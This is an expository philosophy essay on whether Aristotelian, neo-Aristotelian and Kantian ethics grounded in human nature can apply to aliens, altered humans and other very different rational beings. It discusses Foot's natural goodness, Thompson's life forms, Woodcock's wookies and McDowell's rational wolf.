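# Can ethical theories based on human nature apply to very different beings?

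## What it means to ground ethics in human nature

Many ethical theories start from facts about human beings: how they live, what they need, how they reason and what they feel. Theories of sentiment, of which David Hume's is the classic, hold that an act is vicious because people with ordinary sympathies recoil from it. Other theories start from needs. *The Natural*, from Philosophy Experiments, describes Philippa Foot as someone for whom morality begins with recognising objective human needs. Capabilities theories, such as Martha Nussbaum's, start from what human beings are able to do and be, and measure a life by the worthwhile activities open to it. Aristotelian naturalism relies on human nature most explicitly. Its defenders hold that moral virtue is a kind of natural goodness, judged by how human beings characteristically live.

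The authors of these theories had one kind of rational being in view. Philosophers have since imagined others: aliens, altered humans, enhanced animals, artificial minds. Some of these would differ from us in their capacities, and some in temperament, that is, in their standing dispositions to feel sympathy, guilt, fear or anger. To ask whether an ethics of human nature "applies" to such a being is to ask four things at once:

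1. Can a very different being have virtues at all?
2. By what standard should anyone judge its character?
3. Does that standard bind the being itself, so that it has reason to live up to it?
4. How should humans treat it?

Whether a standard applies to a being, whether the being has a reason to meet it, and whether others owe the being anything are separate questions. A wolf that hangs back from the hunt falls short of a standard for wolves, but nobody supposes that the wolf has a reason to reform. A newborn child has no virtues, yet adults owe it a great deal. The child is a moral patient, a being to whom others can owe something for its own sake, but not yet a moral agent, a being whose conduct others can judge morally. An intelligent visitor from another planet might be either or both, and knowing which would not settle whether human justice should matter to the visitor.

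### Aristotle's function argument

Aristotle's version of this approach is the oldest and still the model for the rest. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he looks for a chief good, something for whose sake people do everything else. It must be final, which rules out wealth, since people want wealth for what it brings, and also honour and virtue, since people choose them for the sake of happiness as well as for themselves. It must also be self-sufficient, so that by itself it makes a life desirable and lacking in nothing. Aristotle concludes that only *eudaimonia* meets both conditions. W. D. Ross translated the word as "happiness", but many writers now prefer "flourishing", meaning living well as the kind of being one is, because Aristotle has in mind a way of living rather than a mood.

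He concedes that this is close to a platitude. To give it content, he asks in Book I, chapter 7 what the function of a human being might be, and argues roughly as follows.

1. Where a thing has a function, its good lies in performing that function well. So it is with flute-players and sculptors.
2. Human beings have a function.
3. That function must be peculiar to them. They share nutrition and growth with plants, and perception with the horse and the ox. What remains is an active life of the part of the soul that has reason or obeys it.
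4. A good lyre-player does what any lyre-player does, and does it well. A good human being, then, lives the life of reason well, which means with the excellence appropriate to it.
5. The human good is therefore activity of the soul in accordance with virtue, over a complete life, since one swallow does not make a summer.

"Virtue" here translates *aretē*, which means excellence of any sort, so a knife can have it by being sharp. In ethics, a virtue is a settled character trait that makes a person act, feel and choose well. Such a trait needs guidance from *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, because generosity to the wrong person at the wrong moment is not an excellence. Practical wisdom is the ability to see what a particular situation calls for and to choose it. Modern Aristotelians specify some of what this ability involves. According to *Philippa Foot a snapshot*, in The Philosophers' Magazine,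 Foot held that a person must see that what protects and sustains human life matters more than what is merely pleasant to count as practically rational.

The second step, that human beings have a function, is the weak one. Aristotle supports it with little more than rhetorical questions, asking whether a human being could lack a function when carpenters, tanners, eyes and feet all have one. One can answer that carpenters have a function because people want the things they make, which doesn't show that human beings as such have one.

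The third step causes trouble when the argument is applied to very different beings. Aristotle arrives at reason by eliminating what humans share with the plants and animals he knew, so if there were a second rational species, reason would no longer be peculiar to us. His followers can repair the argument in two ways. They can take the function to be rational life as such, in which case its virtues belong to every rational being. Or they can take it to be rational life led in the human manner, with a human body and human company, in which case the standard is species-relative, meaning that it depends on the kind of being judged. Aristotle's remarks in Book I lean towards the second reading. He objects to Plato's single Form of the Good that a doctor studies the health of man, or of one particular man, not health in general. He also says the self-sufficient life includes parents, children,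 friends and fellow citizens, because human beings are by nature citizens.

### Natural goodness

Modern Aristotelians mostly do not rely on a single human function. Roy (2017), in *Virtue Ethics for Relational Beings*, says he has no interest in finding one. In the second half of the twentieth century, Elizabeth Anscombe and Philippa Foot revived the underlying idea that calling a person good or bad is like calling any living thing good or bad of its kind. Foot told Lewis (2003), in the interview *Philippa Foot (1920-2010)*, that vice is a form of natural defect, and that we describe defects in human beings in the same way as defects in plants and animals.

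Foot had natural goodness in mind, which a living thing has when its parts, operations or character are as its own life form requires. She called goodness secondary when it depends on what some other creature wants, as when soil is good for growing basil or a horse is good for riding. Moosavi's *Neo-Aristotelian naturalism as ethical naturalism* gives the example of an oak's deep roots, which are good because they enable the tree to flourish as an oak, whatever a forester thinks of them.

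A life form is the kind of living thing an individual is, understood as a characteristic way of living. Foot relied on the philosopher Michael Thompson's account of life forms. Thompson also argues that we could not recognise anything as alive without some idea of its life form. In *The Representation of Life*, Thompson (1995) finds knowledge of a life form in the plain sentences of field guides and nature documentaries, such as "the bobcat breeds in spring" and "the domestic cat has four legs". He calls these natural-historical judgments.

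These statements are in a way generalisations about bobcats and cats, but they can be true even when most individuals don't fit them. "The mayfly breeds shortly before dying" is true, though most mayflies die long before they breed. Anscombe noted that human beings have thirty-two teeth, though the average person certainly has fewer. In *Apprehending Human Form*, Thompson (2007) invents a species of jellyfish, the umbrella jelly, that lays hundreds of eggs at a time. "The egg" develops into a polyp and then into an adult, but if even a sizeable share of the eggs did so, the seas would fill with jellyfish within a few generations.

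Adding "in normal conditions" doesn't help either. When we say that water is a liquid in normal conditions, we mean conditions that are normal for us, such as room temperature, and spelling them out teaches us nothing about water. But if bobcats breed only at certain altitudes, that is another fact about bobcats. The judgments also combine in a way that statistics do not. If the S is F and the S is G, then the S is both F and G. But if sixty per cent of a population is tall and sixty per cent is dark-haired, as few as twenty per cent may be both. Thompson points out that if we combine enough of these judgments, we arrive at a true description of the species that fits no member of it, living or dead.

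He needs one rule to get from description to evaluation: from "The S is F" and "This S is not F", we can infer "This S is defective in that it is not F".

- The nine-banded armadillo has four legs.
- This armadillo has three legs.
- So this armadillo is defective in that it lacks a leg.

A three-legged armadillo would still be defective even if traps or disease had left most living armadillos with three legs. Thompson contrasts his rule with one for oddness, on which an animal is odd if it lacks what most of its kind have. He says the majority has "Not much, really" to do with this individual, whereas its life form has "Everything" to do with it, since we were already relying on the life form when we identified the thing as a leg. No premise contains an "ought", but the conclusion is still a modest evaluation. It would interest a vet, but it doesn't imply that the armadillo should do anything.

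The rule as stated is too broad. Blue tits have a blue patch on their heads, so the rule would make a tit without one defective, which Foot did not want. She therefore counted only features that play a part in the life of the species, which for plants and animals means a part in development, self-maintenance or reproduction. A drab peacock is defective because the bright tail attracts a mate, but a blue tit without its patch is merely unusual, assuming the patch plays no such part.

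Whether an individual counts as defective depends on which kind it belongs to. In Thompson's story, a naturalist sees an umbrella jelly for the first time and takes it for a badly deformed cross jelly, a species she knows, with tentacles that are too short and a bell that is too thin. Then she finds a reef full of jellies like it. The specimen was sound, apart perhaps from a few broken tentacles, and she had judged it by the wrong standard. Anyone inclined to call an alien heartless, or a machine defective for lacking pity, may be making the same mistake.

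### From the armadillo to the broken promise

Foot extended her account from animals to morality by judging the will as we judge faculties such as sight, by the standard of the creature's own kind. Domestic cats cannot see the colour change when a tomato ripens. This is not a defect in a cat's eyesight, but a person who cannot see the change has poor colour vision. Foot treated practical reason, the capacity to act on considerations one takes as reasons, as the same sort of faculty. Injustice would then be a defect of the human will, roughly as colour-blindness is a defect of human eyesight.

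Her test case is a promise. An anthropologist has promised a Malayan man never to photograph him. Later he has the chance to take a valuable picture without being found out. As Moral Apologetics, in *John Hare's God's Command, 4.4.3, "The Good Promise-Keeper"*, reports her reasoning, a promise is a special tool that human beings invented for the better conduct of their lives, and to use it is to create an obligation. The obligation is not absolute, but the mere harmlessness of breaking it does not cancel it. Laid out like the armadillo's case, the argument runs:

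- Human beings bind themselves by promises and keep them, and their common life depends on it.
- This man breaks his promises whenever he can do so safely.
- So this man is defective, as a human being, in his will.

The harmlessness of the secret photograph is a smaller problem for Foot's view than it seems. A three-legged armadillo in a zoo may manage without its fourth leg because the keeper brings its food, but it is still defective because armadillos need four legs to live as armadillos do. Foot similarly located the fault in the person's disposition, regardless of how much harm a single breach does.

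But an armadillo's four legs can get it to its food without its thinking about them, whereas promising works only among creatures who treat "I promised" as a reason in itself. In an appendix to *The Representation of Life* that he wrote after Foot's book *Natural Goodness* appeared in 2001, Thompson separates three claims that her readers tend to conflate. The logical claim is that a life form could include reasoning of this kind, in which a creature acts because it promised and not to get something else it wants. The local claim, which one can deny while accepting the logical claim, is that human beings do reason this way. The substantive claim is that a human being who reasons soundly acts on considerations that include justice, benevolence and prudence.

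The substantive claim is the most open to challenge. Natural-historical judgments such as "human beings keep their promises" are not about frequencies, so counting kept and broken promises can neither support nor refute them. Suppose a cynic proposes that human beings keep promises to their friends and cheat strangers, and that this too has served them well. Both judgments have the right form, and both give promise-keeping a part in human life. Foot's reply to such cynics began from basic needs. People must be able to sleep without fearing that a passing stranger will think it all right to kill them or take their tools, so their norms have to forbid murder and theft. This argument establishes a minimum, but it does not obviously extend to the case of the anthropologist and his camera.

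Schwartz (2017) argues that humans are not in a position to construct a reasonably comprehensive account of human nature, and that Foot's framework cannot settle moral disputes without one. Levy (2009) allows that Foot may have described some sort of goodness, but denies that it can serve as a foundation for practical rationality or for anything like the traditional virtues. Moosavi describes a third objection, from critics who want biology to supply the account of human nature. They point out that traits that promote survival and reproduction make a poor list of virtues.

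Thompson rejects the demand for evidence. He thinks we know that justice belongs to sound human reasoning from within, as creatures who reason that way, and not by studying humans from outside as we would study jellyfish. The fact that we reason that way is part of what makes it true. At this level, he says, our confidence is groundless. This is candid, and it answers the charge that Foot was doing amateur zoology. But it also means that the argument about the armadillo supports the argument about the promise-breaker less than it first seemed to. Both use the same respectable form of inference, but a naturalist could check only the premise about armadillos. For a species whose reasoning we do not share, we would have neither a naturalist's evidence nor an insider's knowledge of what sound reasoning is.

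### Hursthouse's ends

Rosalind Hursthouse tried to give the human premise more substance. In *Good Reasons and Natural Ends*, Settegast counts her *On Virtue Ethics* (1999) among the few systematic treatments of modern virtue ethics. The last part of Hursthouse's book builds up a standard for human beings in stages, starting from plants. On her account, a plant is good of its kind if its parts and operations serve its own survival and the continuance of its species. Animals also act, and the more complex ones have desires and emotions, so she evaluates these too. For example, an animal with sound jaws is still defective if it does not want to eat.

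Animals that can feel have another end, the enjoyment and freedom from pain characteristic of their kind. Roy explains that Hursthouse judges them by this standard, not by adding up pleasures and subtracting pains. A dog that feels no pain is a worse specimen, because pain keeps dogs alive. An animal that suffers in giving birth has nothing wrong with it if such suffering is normal for its kind. Social animals have a further end, the good functioning of the group, and a group functions well when it helps its members achieve the other three ends. A wolf that will not hunt with the pack is defective in this respect, and so is an ape that will not groom its fellows.

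Hursthouse considered whether reason adds a fifth end. She rejected preparing the soul for an afterlife because it goes beyond naturalism, and contemplation because even philosophers have balked at following Aristotle that far. Other animals live more or less as their nature determines, so a patient observer can learn what is characteristic of them, but human beings can use reason to examine how they live, think of alternatives and change. She concluded that the characteristic human way of going on is a rational way, meaning any way that people can rightly see as good and as something they have reason to do.

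Hursthouse accepted the odd consequence that the characteristic human way of living may be uncommon among humans, even though sound specimens outnumber defective ones in most species. A survey of human habits therefore will not tell us what a good human being is like.

This view also invites the suspicion that human nature no longer plays a part in the theory. If our characteristic way of life is whatever we can rightly see as good, we seem to need an ethics before we can describe the species. Hursthouse replies that the four ends still constrain the answer. *On Virtue Ethics 10*, a reader's notes on the relevant chapter, gives the example of the impersonal benevolence that Peter Singer recommends, a concern for everyone's welfare that makes no exception for one's own family. It might do no harm to the individual's survival or enjoyment, but Hursthouse thinks its advocates must show that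 it would also serve the continuance of the species and the working of human groups. So the ends exclude some things, or at least require a defence of them, but they do not pick out one way of life. In *The Promise and Limits of Natural Normativity in a Neo-Aristotelian Virtue Ethics*, Clewell groups Hursthouse with Nussbaum and John McDowell against Foot, and finds that neither camp succeeds on its own.

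The list of ends is open to revision too. Roy examines what prolonged solitary confinement does to prisoners' minds and concludes that Hursthouse left out an end, giving one another recognition, which has its own virtues, such as attentiveness. If he is right, the ways human beings break down are evidence of what they should be like. A creature unharmed by years of isolation would provide no such evidence and might not need the virtues he derives from it. The other ends need not apply to every species either. On Hursthouse's scheme, members of a rational species that lived alone and felt neither pleasure nor pain would be evaluated only by how well they were suited to survive and continue their species, and the best of them might be nothing like good people.

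## Virtues relative to each kind of being

An Aristotelian can accept that a rational species might have best members who are nothing like good people. A healthy tortoise moves in a way that would count as lame in a hare, but this doesn't show that hares cannot be lame. Character could work the same way. Each rational life form would have its own virtues, as each sighted animal has its own kind of good sight, and the theory would extend to aliens by keeping its form and changing its content.

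### Fish, beasts and gods

Aristotle already treats the good as relative to species in Book VI, chapter 7 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where he separates practical wisdom from philosophic wisdom. What is white or straight is the same for everyone, he says, but what is healthy or good differs between human beings and fish. If philosophic wisdom were knowledge of one's own good, each species would need its own, just as no single art of medicine treats all living things. He adds that it makes no difference if humans are the best of the animals, because other things, such as the heavenly bodies, are far more divine. He also notes that people attribute practical wisdom to the animals that show foresight about their own lives.

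Virtue applies to fewer kinds of being than the good does. In Book VII, chapter 1 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle denies virtue and vice to both beasts and gods. A god's state is higher than virtue, and a beast's is different in kind from vice. Beasts, in his view, do not deliberate and choose. In Book X, chapter 8, he argues that it would be absurd to picture the gods making contracts and returning deposits, standing firm in danger, or giving money away, since they would have no one to give it to. They also have no bad appetites for temperance to restrain.

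Aristotle never considered a creature like a Martian who can reason but can also be hungry, frightened or cheated. Such a Martian is neither a beast nor a god, and his grounds for excluding beasts and gods do not exclude it. His remark about fish suggests that its good would be specific to its kind.

### Martians in Foot and Thompson

Aristotle's modern followers are more explicit. *Aristotelian Naturalism vs. Mutants, Aliens, and the Great Red Dragon* (Woodcock, 2018) cites passages in which Foot, Hursthouse and two later defenders of Aristotelian naturalism, Micah Lott and John Hacker-Wright, present the view as species-relative.

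In a footnote to *Natural Goodness*, Foot imagined rational beings on another planet who cannot think calmly about their own future. It might be rational for them to pair off, with each partner making the other's decisions about the future. A human adult who handed over every such decision to a friend would be reasoning badly. Members of both species need someone to look after their future, but one difference in temperament is enough to change what counts as prudence.

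Thompson goes much further in *Apprehending Human Form*. He asks how widely philosophers mean their moral principles to apply. A philosopher who says when it is permissible to divert a runaway trolley might be speaking about the customs of the modern West, about human beings, or about Martians as well, and few say which. For the Aristotelian, such a verdict can apply at most to beings with the human life form. Even if Martians have eyes, we cannot say what good sight would be for them, and Thompson thinks we are just as ignorant of what would give them a reason to act.

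In Plato's dialogues, Thrasymachus and Callicles argue that justice is mere convention and that people who take it seriously are stunted. Anscombe, Foot and Hursthouse deny this of human beings, but Thompson thinks they should grant that it might be true of Martians. He suggests that they "confess to immoralism about the Martians".

Part of the theory could still apply to Martians. In *What is it to Wrong Someone?*, Thompson separates what he calls formal Footianism from local Footianism. Formal Footianism explains genuine reasons and values in terms of natural goodness and, if true, is true wherever there are thinking agents. Local Footianism is the claim that justice and prudence are virtues in human beings. There could be an intelligent life form for which prudence is the only fundamental virtue. Its philosophers could accept formal Footianism unchanged and still list different virtues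 for their own kind.

There is a strong case for dividing the theory this way. Natural goodness does not depend on what outsiders want, so a Martian would not count as vicious merely because humans found it inconvenient or alarming. Critics would also be judging the Martian by its own standard rather than imposing a foreign one. Thompson compares a life form to a language that physical matter can speak. On this comparison, faulting a Martian for lacking human justice would be like correcting a Frenchman's French by the rules of English.

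On Thompson's account, it is harder to see how a human and a Martian could disagree about ethics than how speakers of different languages could disagree about the weather. He holds that the concept *human* works rather like the word "I", which refers to whoever uses it. A Martian could have the equivalent concept and would use it to refer to Martians. If a human ambassador claims that one has reason to honour a treaty and a Martian ambassador replies that one has none, each may be right about its own kind, though they still have a conflict to settle.

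Thompson's agnosticism about Martian virtue also need not be permanent. He allows that Martians might learn about human justice by "a subtle sort of field-work", and humans could presumably study Martian virtue in the same way. Such work would have limits, because a Martian who interviewed both Socrates and Callicles would hear two incompatible accounts of how a sound human being reasons. Humans choose between them using their own practical judgment, which the Martian might not share.

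### Woodcock's aliens

Thompson's Martians are so alien that we may not mind having no moral guidance to offer them. Woodcock's objection concerns aliens who are strikingly like us, such as elves and wookies, the large creatures of the *Star Wars* films. They talk, plan, make friends and stay loyal to them. If moral norms belong to the human life form, those norms do not directly apply to a wookie, and the theory seems unable to call a treacherous wookie unjust or dishonest.

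Woodcock finds this especially odd in a theory that makes practical reason so central. According to Moosavi's summary, these philosophers characterise human flourishing by the capacity to recognise reasons, respond to them and act in light of them, and they take the moral virtues to consist in exercising this capacity well. Apart from the word "human", this description would also fit a wookie.

An obvious reply is that the same norms bind all rational creatures, but Woodcock argues that this would turn the view into Kant's, with a story about species attached that does no work. He builds a different reply on the Aristotelians' behalf:

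- Each rational species, including ours, has its own norms of practical reason.
- Species that coordinate in similar ways to survive and reproduce will probably have norms that overlap.

On this reply, wookies and human beings each ought to keep faith with their friends because their own kind's way of life depends on it. The two requirements don't derive from a common law of reason, just as the need of both hawks and humans to focus their eyes doesn't derive from a common design for all eyes. Woodcock thinks the possibility of such overlap is enough to remove the initial impression that the theory is wrong.

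He concedes that some aliens may live so differently that they share no norms with us, and that some might be vicious by our standards. He also sees that the reply worsens the Pollyanna Problem, the critics' charge that Aristotelian naturalists take too rosy a view of human nature. If the norms of each species depend on the accidents of its development, it is harder to trust that ours are good. The reply still works for the friendly wookie, because the theory can criticise its treachery, provided that we know enough about wookies.

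### How much overlap to expect

On this reply, a human norm can apply to another kind of being only if whatever supports the norm in human life has a counterpart in that being's life. Foot derived the prohibition of murder and theft partly from the need to sleep without fearing passing strangers. A species that sleeps and uses tools would need a similar prohibition, but one whose members never slept and could regrow severed body parts would need it less. Promising is useful to people who must rely on others later, when they can no longer watch or compel them. Creatures who could inspect each other's intentions directly might manage without it.

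The overlap between our virtues and another being's need not shrink gradually as its life becomes less like ours. Foot's anxious planners differ from us in one disposition and could otherwise be very like us. Among them, self-reliance about the future would be a fault, and fidelity to one's partner would matter far more than fidelity to any one friend matters to most of us, since a faithless partner could ruin a life. A single difference in temperament can change which traits are virtues and how much they matter. Conversely, a creature with a very different body might still need honesty for familiar reasons, if it lived by pooling information with others who could mislead it. So resemblance to human beings is a poor guide to a being's virtues unless we know which features of human life each virtue depends on.

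The virtues of different species may also overlap more in general terms than in detail. Many social species would need some restraint on killing their fellows, but they would not all need the same rules about who may lie, who owns what, or how much a parent may demand of a child. Someone who expects wookies to be broadly honest may be right and still misjudge most of what a particular wookie does.

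Even if wookies and humans have exactly the same norms, Woodcock's reply shows only that wookies should be just to other wookies and humans to other humans, not that either species should be just to the other. Similarly, two wolf packs may have identical habits of cooperation, but it doesn't follow that either will cooperate with the other.

Thompson gives a reason to think that the gap is deep. He distinguishes doing wrong from wronging someone. If you kill a woman named Sylvia so that her organs can save five patients, you wrong her as well as breaking a rule, because you owed it to her not to kill her. But if you lie to someone whose questions are unjustly intrusive, you may act shamefully without wronging anyone. Justice, in Thompson's sense, concerns what one person owes to another. He argues that this relation can exist only between parties who come under a single order of justice,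 and that two separate orders with the same content are not enough.

Thompson illustrates this with two peoples on opposite sides of the Alps, the Lombards and the Schlombards, who by pure coincidence have developed exactly the same contract law. A Lombard and a Schlombard meet on a pass, go through the ceremony, and believe they have made a contract. He thinks they have not, because each is invoking the law of their own people, and no single law covers them both.

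If justice comes from a shared life form, a human and a wookie with matching virtues are in the position of these two travellers. So are we and our "twin humans", exact duplicates of us who evolved independently on Twin Earth, a distant planet in a well-known thought experiment. On the Aristotelian view as Thompson reconstructs it, neither party could wrong the other at their first meeting. He regards this as a real drawback, since someone might well feel that a human being can wrong a Martian as much as another human being. But he sees serious problems with the Humean and Kantian alternatives too.

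Thompson offers the Aristotelian some defence. He thinks reflection on the twentieth century has more or less established that no human being may kill another for the sake of some beautiful purpose. When Stalin had the blind wandering minstrels of Ukraine shot, he wronged every one of them, whatever communism was going to bring. No comparable history supports our intuitions about Martians. Shared practices could also develop between two species and come to bind them, much as Hume thought conventions of justice bind people. Until then, other virtues might protect aliens, and kindness is an obvious candidate.

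Thompson's own criticism of Hume weakens the last suggestion. Hume thought benevolence could govern our dealings with outsiders. Thompson replies that a benevolent person with no duty of justice towards outsiders might kill a few of them to benefit many more. By the same reasoning, a kind human could cut up one Martian to save five others. Sylvia's claim against being killed rules this out in her case, but the Martian has no such claim.

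### Same body, different standard

Species-relative standards have another odd result, which concerns individuals rather than relations between species. One set of facts supervenes on another when the first cannot differ unless the second does too. Most philosophers think that ethical facts supervene on natural facts in some such way. If two people are alike in every natural respect, one cannot be kind and the other cruel.

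In his book *Life and Action* (2008), Thompson imagines two plant species that evolved separately, one in the Arctic and one in Brazil, whose seeds happen to be alike in every physical detail. Suppose that we plant one seed of each in Brazil and that they grow into indistinguishable plants. One is a fine specimen of the Brazilian species. The other may be a deformed specimen of the Arctic one, if Arctic plants should be short and white-flowered and this one is tall and red. The same can happen with character:

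1. Whether an individual's traits are good depends on the standard of its life form.
2. Its life form depends on its descent, and not only on what it is like in itself.
3. Two life forms with different standards could have members who are alike in every intrinsic respect.
4. So two individuals could be alike in every intrinsic respect and differ in goodness.

Suppose Callicles is right about justice for a species of Martians, and one of them happens to develop into an exact duplicate of a just and generous human woman. The two have the same thoughts and are moved by the same appeals. If virtues are relative to each kind of being, justice is an excellence in the woman but a defect in the Martian.

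Twin humans do not raise this problem. Thompson insists that they belong to a different life form from ours, even though their medical textbooks would match ours word for word. But the standards for the two life forms have the same content, so a woman and her twin are evaluated the same way. Thompson's most extreme case is a part-for-part duplicate of himself that lightning accidentally produces from sand or swamp muck. He argues in *Life and Action* that the creature has no life form because it has no ancestors, and that without a life form there are no grounds for describing it as alive. On this view, if it walked into his department and seemed to comfort an anxious student patiently, it would not be showing patience or any other virtue.

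These results are strange, but they involve no contradiction. Many ordinary properties depend on history. A perfect copy of a banknote, for example, is still a forgery because of its origin. If the natural facts about an individual include its descent, then the Martian and the woman in Leeds differ in those facts, and goodness can still supervene on them. An objector therefore has to show that this difference in descent is irrelevant to goodness.

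### Virtue and benefit

A recent objection tries to show this from Foot's own commitments. Foot did not think that virtue always benefits the virtuous person, since courage can get a brave person killed. But she held that there must be a systematic connection between natural goodness and benefit, and she told Lewis that we cannot wholly separate virtue from happiness. Her treatment of honeybees relies on such a connection. A returning bee dances, and other bees use the dance to find nectar. Foot wrote that if other bees turned out not to use the dance, there would be nothing wrong with a bee that failed to dance, unless dancing benefited the dancer itself.

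Suppose that some deer stray into an almost impenetrable thicket with plenty of food, where no predator can follow. They breed there, and although they are slow, this does them no harm. They still count as defective members of their species because swift deer live in the surrounding forest. Then a new and very fast predator kills all the deer outside. Centuries later, people have forgotten that deer were ever swift. Naturalists describe the thicket herd as a species that survives by hiding, and by that description its members are not defective.

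One of these later deer could have the same genes as a deer of the first generation and live exactly the same life in the same surroundings, with the same food, safety and offspring. Yet the earlier deer was defective and the later one is not. The only differences are what happened to other deer and what humans remember, and neither ever affected either animal. If goodness can change while everything that bears on the individual's benefit stays the same, the connection between goodness and benefit begins to look accidental.

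Thompson can accept this more easily than Foot can. He noted in the margin of a 1999 draft of her book that her account was circular, because the life that a creature's traits are supposed to serve is just what the natural-historical judgments describe. Foot barely changed the passage. She seems to have wanted benefit to be an independent check on those judgments, so that a description of how bees live could become outdated when dancing no longer helped them.

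Foot met the same difficulty with rational beings. In her notebooks for 2006 she imagined Martians who become so nervous at any thought of the distant future that it is rational for them to avoid such thoughts. They may sensibly go on smoking, although a human who knew the same medical facts should stop. She then imagined one Martian who can think about his future as calmly as a human. He might do better to give up smoking and live longer, and if so, practical rationality may not be relative to the species. Foot wondered whether one could tell a natural history of Martians in which dying sooner was better for them, but she reached no clear answer. On Thompson's principles, the calm Martian is a defective Martian. That view is consistent, but it hardly seems to give him a reason to keep smoking.

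The proposed repair is to judge an individual by whether its dispositions reliably secure the goods of its life in the environment where it actually lives, rather than by the standard of its species. Hursthouse had already allowed that if part of a species adapts well to a hostile environment, we may reclassify it as a subspecies and withdraw our earlier judgment that its members were defective. The proposal goes further, since a deer that left the thicket for the forest would come under a new standard within its own lifetime. Individuals with the same intrinsic properties and immediate surroundings would then always be equally good.

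The reliability requirement is meant to keep a being from counting as sound under the new standard merely because it is lucky. A three-legged stallion may sire a thousand foals by artificial insemination, but he is not a sound horse, because missing a leg would ruin him under the normal conditions of equine life. A slow deer in a stable thicket doesn't depend on luck in this way. The distinction is not always clear, however. Foot thought that a slow deer in a zoo was still defective, but a zoo that has kept deer safe for centuries begins to resemble the thicket.

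For rational beings, the repair changes what "relative to each kind" means. A wookie who grew up in a human town and lived as its neighbours did would be judged by much the same standard as they are, whatever its ancestry, and the calm Martian would have good reason to stop smoking. But human beings have the same freedom. A confidence trickster who reliably prospers among trusting strangers could claim that he too has found a way of living with its own virtues. To answer him, a defender of the repair must count the community's good as part of each member's good, and show that this is true of the trickster as well as his victims. Foot could appeal to what human beings as such need from one another, but under the repair that appeal no longer settles the matter.

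## Virtues shared by all rational beings

If the central moral norms came from reasoning itself rather than from the way a species lives, they would apply to the confidence trickster, the calm Martian and the wookie, because all three deliberate. We could then judge a being's character without knowing its ancestry.

This would also remove some of the oddities of making virtues relative to each kind of being. A just woman and her Martian duplicate reason in the same way, so the same traits would be virtues in both. A human and a Martian meeting for the first time would already be under the same law, so each could wrong the other. The view also fits how people argue. If someone objects that a plan would kill an innocent stranger, it would be strange for a listener who understood her perfectly to reply that such reasons are only for humans.

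### McDowell's rational wolf

John McDowell's essay "Two Sorts of Naturalism" (1995) contains the best-known argument that reason changes what facts about a species can settle. McDowell was arguing against Foot. He wrote before she published *Natural Goodness*, but Hendley (2009) notes in *Reassuring Ourselves of the Reality of Ethical Reasons* that he was attacking basically the same position she went on to develop in that book.

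Wolves need to hunt together to get enough meat, and an ordinary wolf has an impulse to join in. If it hangs back, it is simply defective. McDowell supposes that some wolves acquire reason. Such a wolf can step back from its impulse and ask, "Why should I do this?" It may notice the attractive alternative of idling through the hunt and taking a share of the meat anyway.

The fact that wolves hunt in packs doesn't settle whether a rational wolf should. Natural-historical judgments like this one are not claims about every individual, so the wolf cannot simply apply them to itself. It may not need to cooperate even though wolves do, just as a particular person may not have thirty-two teeth even though human beings do. The wolf's urge to hunt with the others doesn't settle the question either, because that urge is what it is asking about. Whyman points out in *Dialectical Aristotelianism* that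 this freedom is so extensive that rational wolves would have to be able to consider becoming vegetarians, whatever their stomachs were like.

Facts about wolves still matter to the decision. A wolf that cannot digest grass has good reason not to try living on it. McDowell holds that a creature's biological constitution, which he calls its first nature, limits what it can sensibly decide but does not settle the decision. On Whyman's reading, the mere fact that wolves hunt in packs gives a rational wolf no reason to do so, but it does have a reason if hunting in packs is how wolves best get what they need. Even this does not show that the idler should join in, since it gives him a reason to want the pack to hunt, and the pack will hunt without him.

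Foot would have said that the wolf's question is mistaken. *The Grammar of Goodness* (Voorhoeve, 2009) describes her late view that acting on certain reasons, including moral ones, is part of practical rationality. To ask why one should do what it is rational to do is then "to ask for a reason where reasons must a priori come to an end". *Foot without Achilles' Heel* (Hlobil and Nieswandt) defends her in a related way, denying that she derives our other obligations from an obligation to be a good human being. A woman who visits a sick friend does so because he is ill, and she doesn't also need to want to be a good human being. So a wolf who does not care about being a good wolf does not yet show a gap in Foot's theory.

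This answers the question "Why be a good wolf?" well, but the idler can ask a narrower one. He can agree that there is nothing more to ask once he knows what it is rational for him to do, and still ask whether that includes doing his share. Foot would have to answer that sound reasoning in wolves does include it. But the idler has found that he can reason fluently without reaching that conclusion, so he will want to know what mistake he made.

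### Second nature

McDowell thinks practical wisdom comes from upbringing and that the bare facts about a species cannot supply it. Schuringa (2022), in *Second Nature, Phronēsis, and Ethical Outlooks*, traces the idea to Book II of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, which McDowell reads with the help of the historian of philosophy Myles Burnyeat. Children are not born good but become good by doing good acts under guidance, coming to enjoy them, and gradually learning to explain why they are good. Practical wisdom eventually becomes second nature to them in the everyday sense, as driving does to a driver. This process is natural because growing up this way is part of an ordinary human life. A trained dog also has a second nature, as McDowell uses the term, but it cannot ask whether the commands it is given are good.

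A person who has had such an upbringing sees a friend's illness as a reason to visit, and doesn't have to derive that reason from anything about the species. McDowell insists that such reasons exist whether or not anyone has learned to see them. She can question what she was taught, but only by relying on her other beliefs. McDowell uses the philosopher Otto Neurath's image to compare her to a sailor who rebuilds his ship at sea, replacing some planks while he stands on the others.

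Schuringa draws a distinction that bears on whether rational wolves with a good upbringing would see the same reasons as humans. McDowell uses "second nature" both for practical wisdom and for the ethical outlooks of particular cultures. Unlike an outlook, practical wisdom has no rivals, because it unifies the ethical virtues. Schuringa argues that practical wisdom stays the same while outlooks vary, and borrows from Jonathan Lear a case in which a whole outlook is wiped out and another has to replace it. Someone could extend this argument to other planets and treat the Martian way of life as one more outlook in which the same practical wisdom can operate.

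But the extension is doubtful. Human cultures differ greatly, but they all educate human children, and education works on existing dispositions. A child learns to enjoy sharing partly because she already likes pleasing people. A creature without that liking might go through the same lessons and learn only which acts bring punishment. McDowell could reply that the creature had failed to see reasons that were there anyway, but his account of how people come to see reasons doesn't show that it has missed any. Two of his readers think the account lacks support even for humans. Clewell argues that McDowell and Nussbaum rely on reflection from within an ethical perspective, which leaves ethics too unstable to count as moral realism. Hendley thinks McDowell needs something like Foot's naturalism to secure the realism he wants, which would make ethics depend on the species again.

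### Kant's law

Immanuel Kant argues that the moral law is the same for every rational being. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he says that the command not to lie holds for all rational beings, not only humans. Kant calls requirements that depend on what a person wants hypothetical imperatives. For example, someone who wants to be fit should exercise, but can stop if they no longer want to be fit. He thinks moral requirements are categorical, meaning that they apply regardless of what one wants. They therefore cannot be based on a desire, or on a feature of human nature that another rational being might lack. Kant concludes that only the form of law itself can be their basis, so the basic principle is to act only on maxims that one could also will as universal laws. God would act on this principle too, but would not feel it as a command, since he has no inclinations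 that conflict with it.

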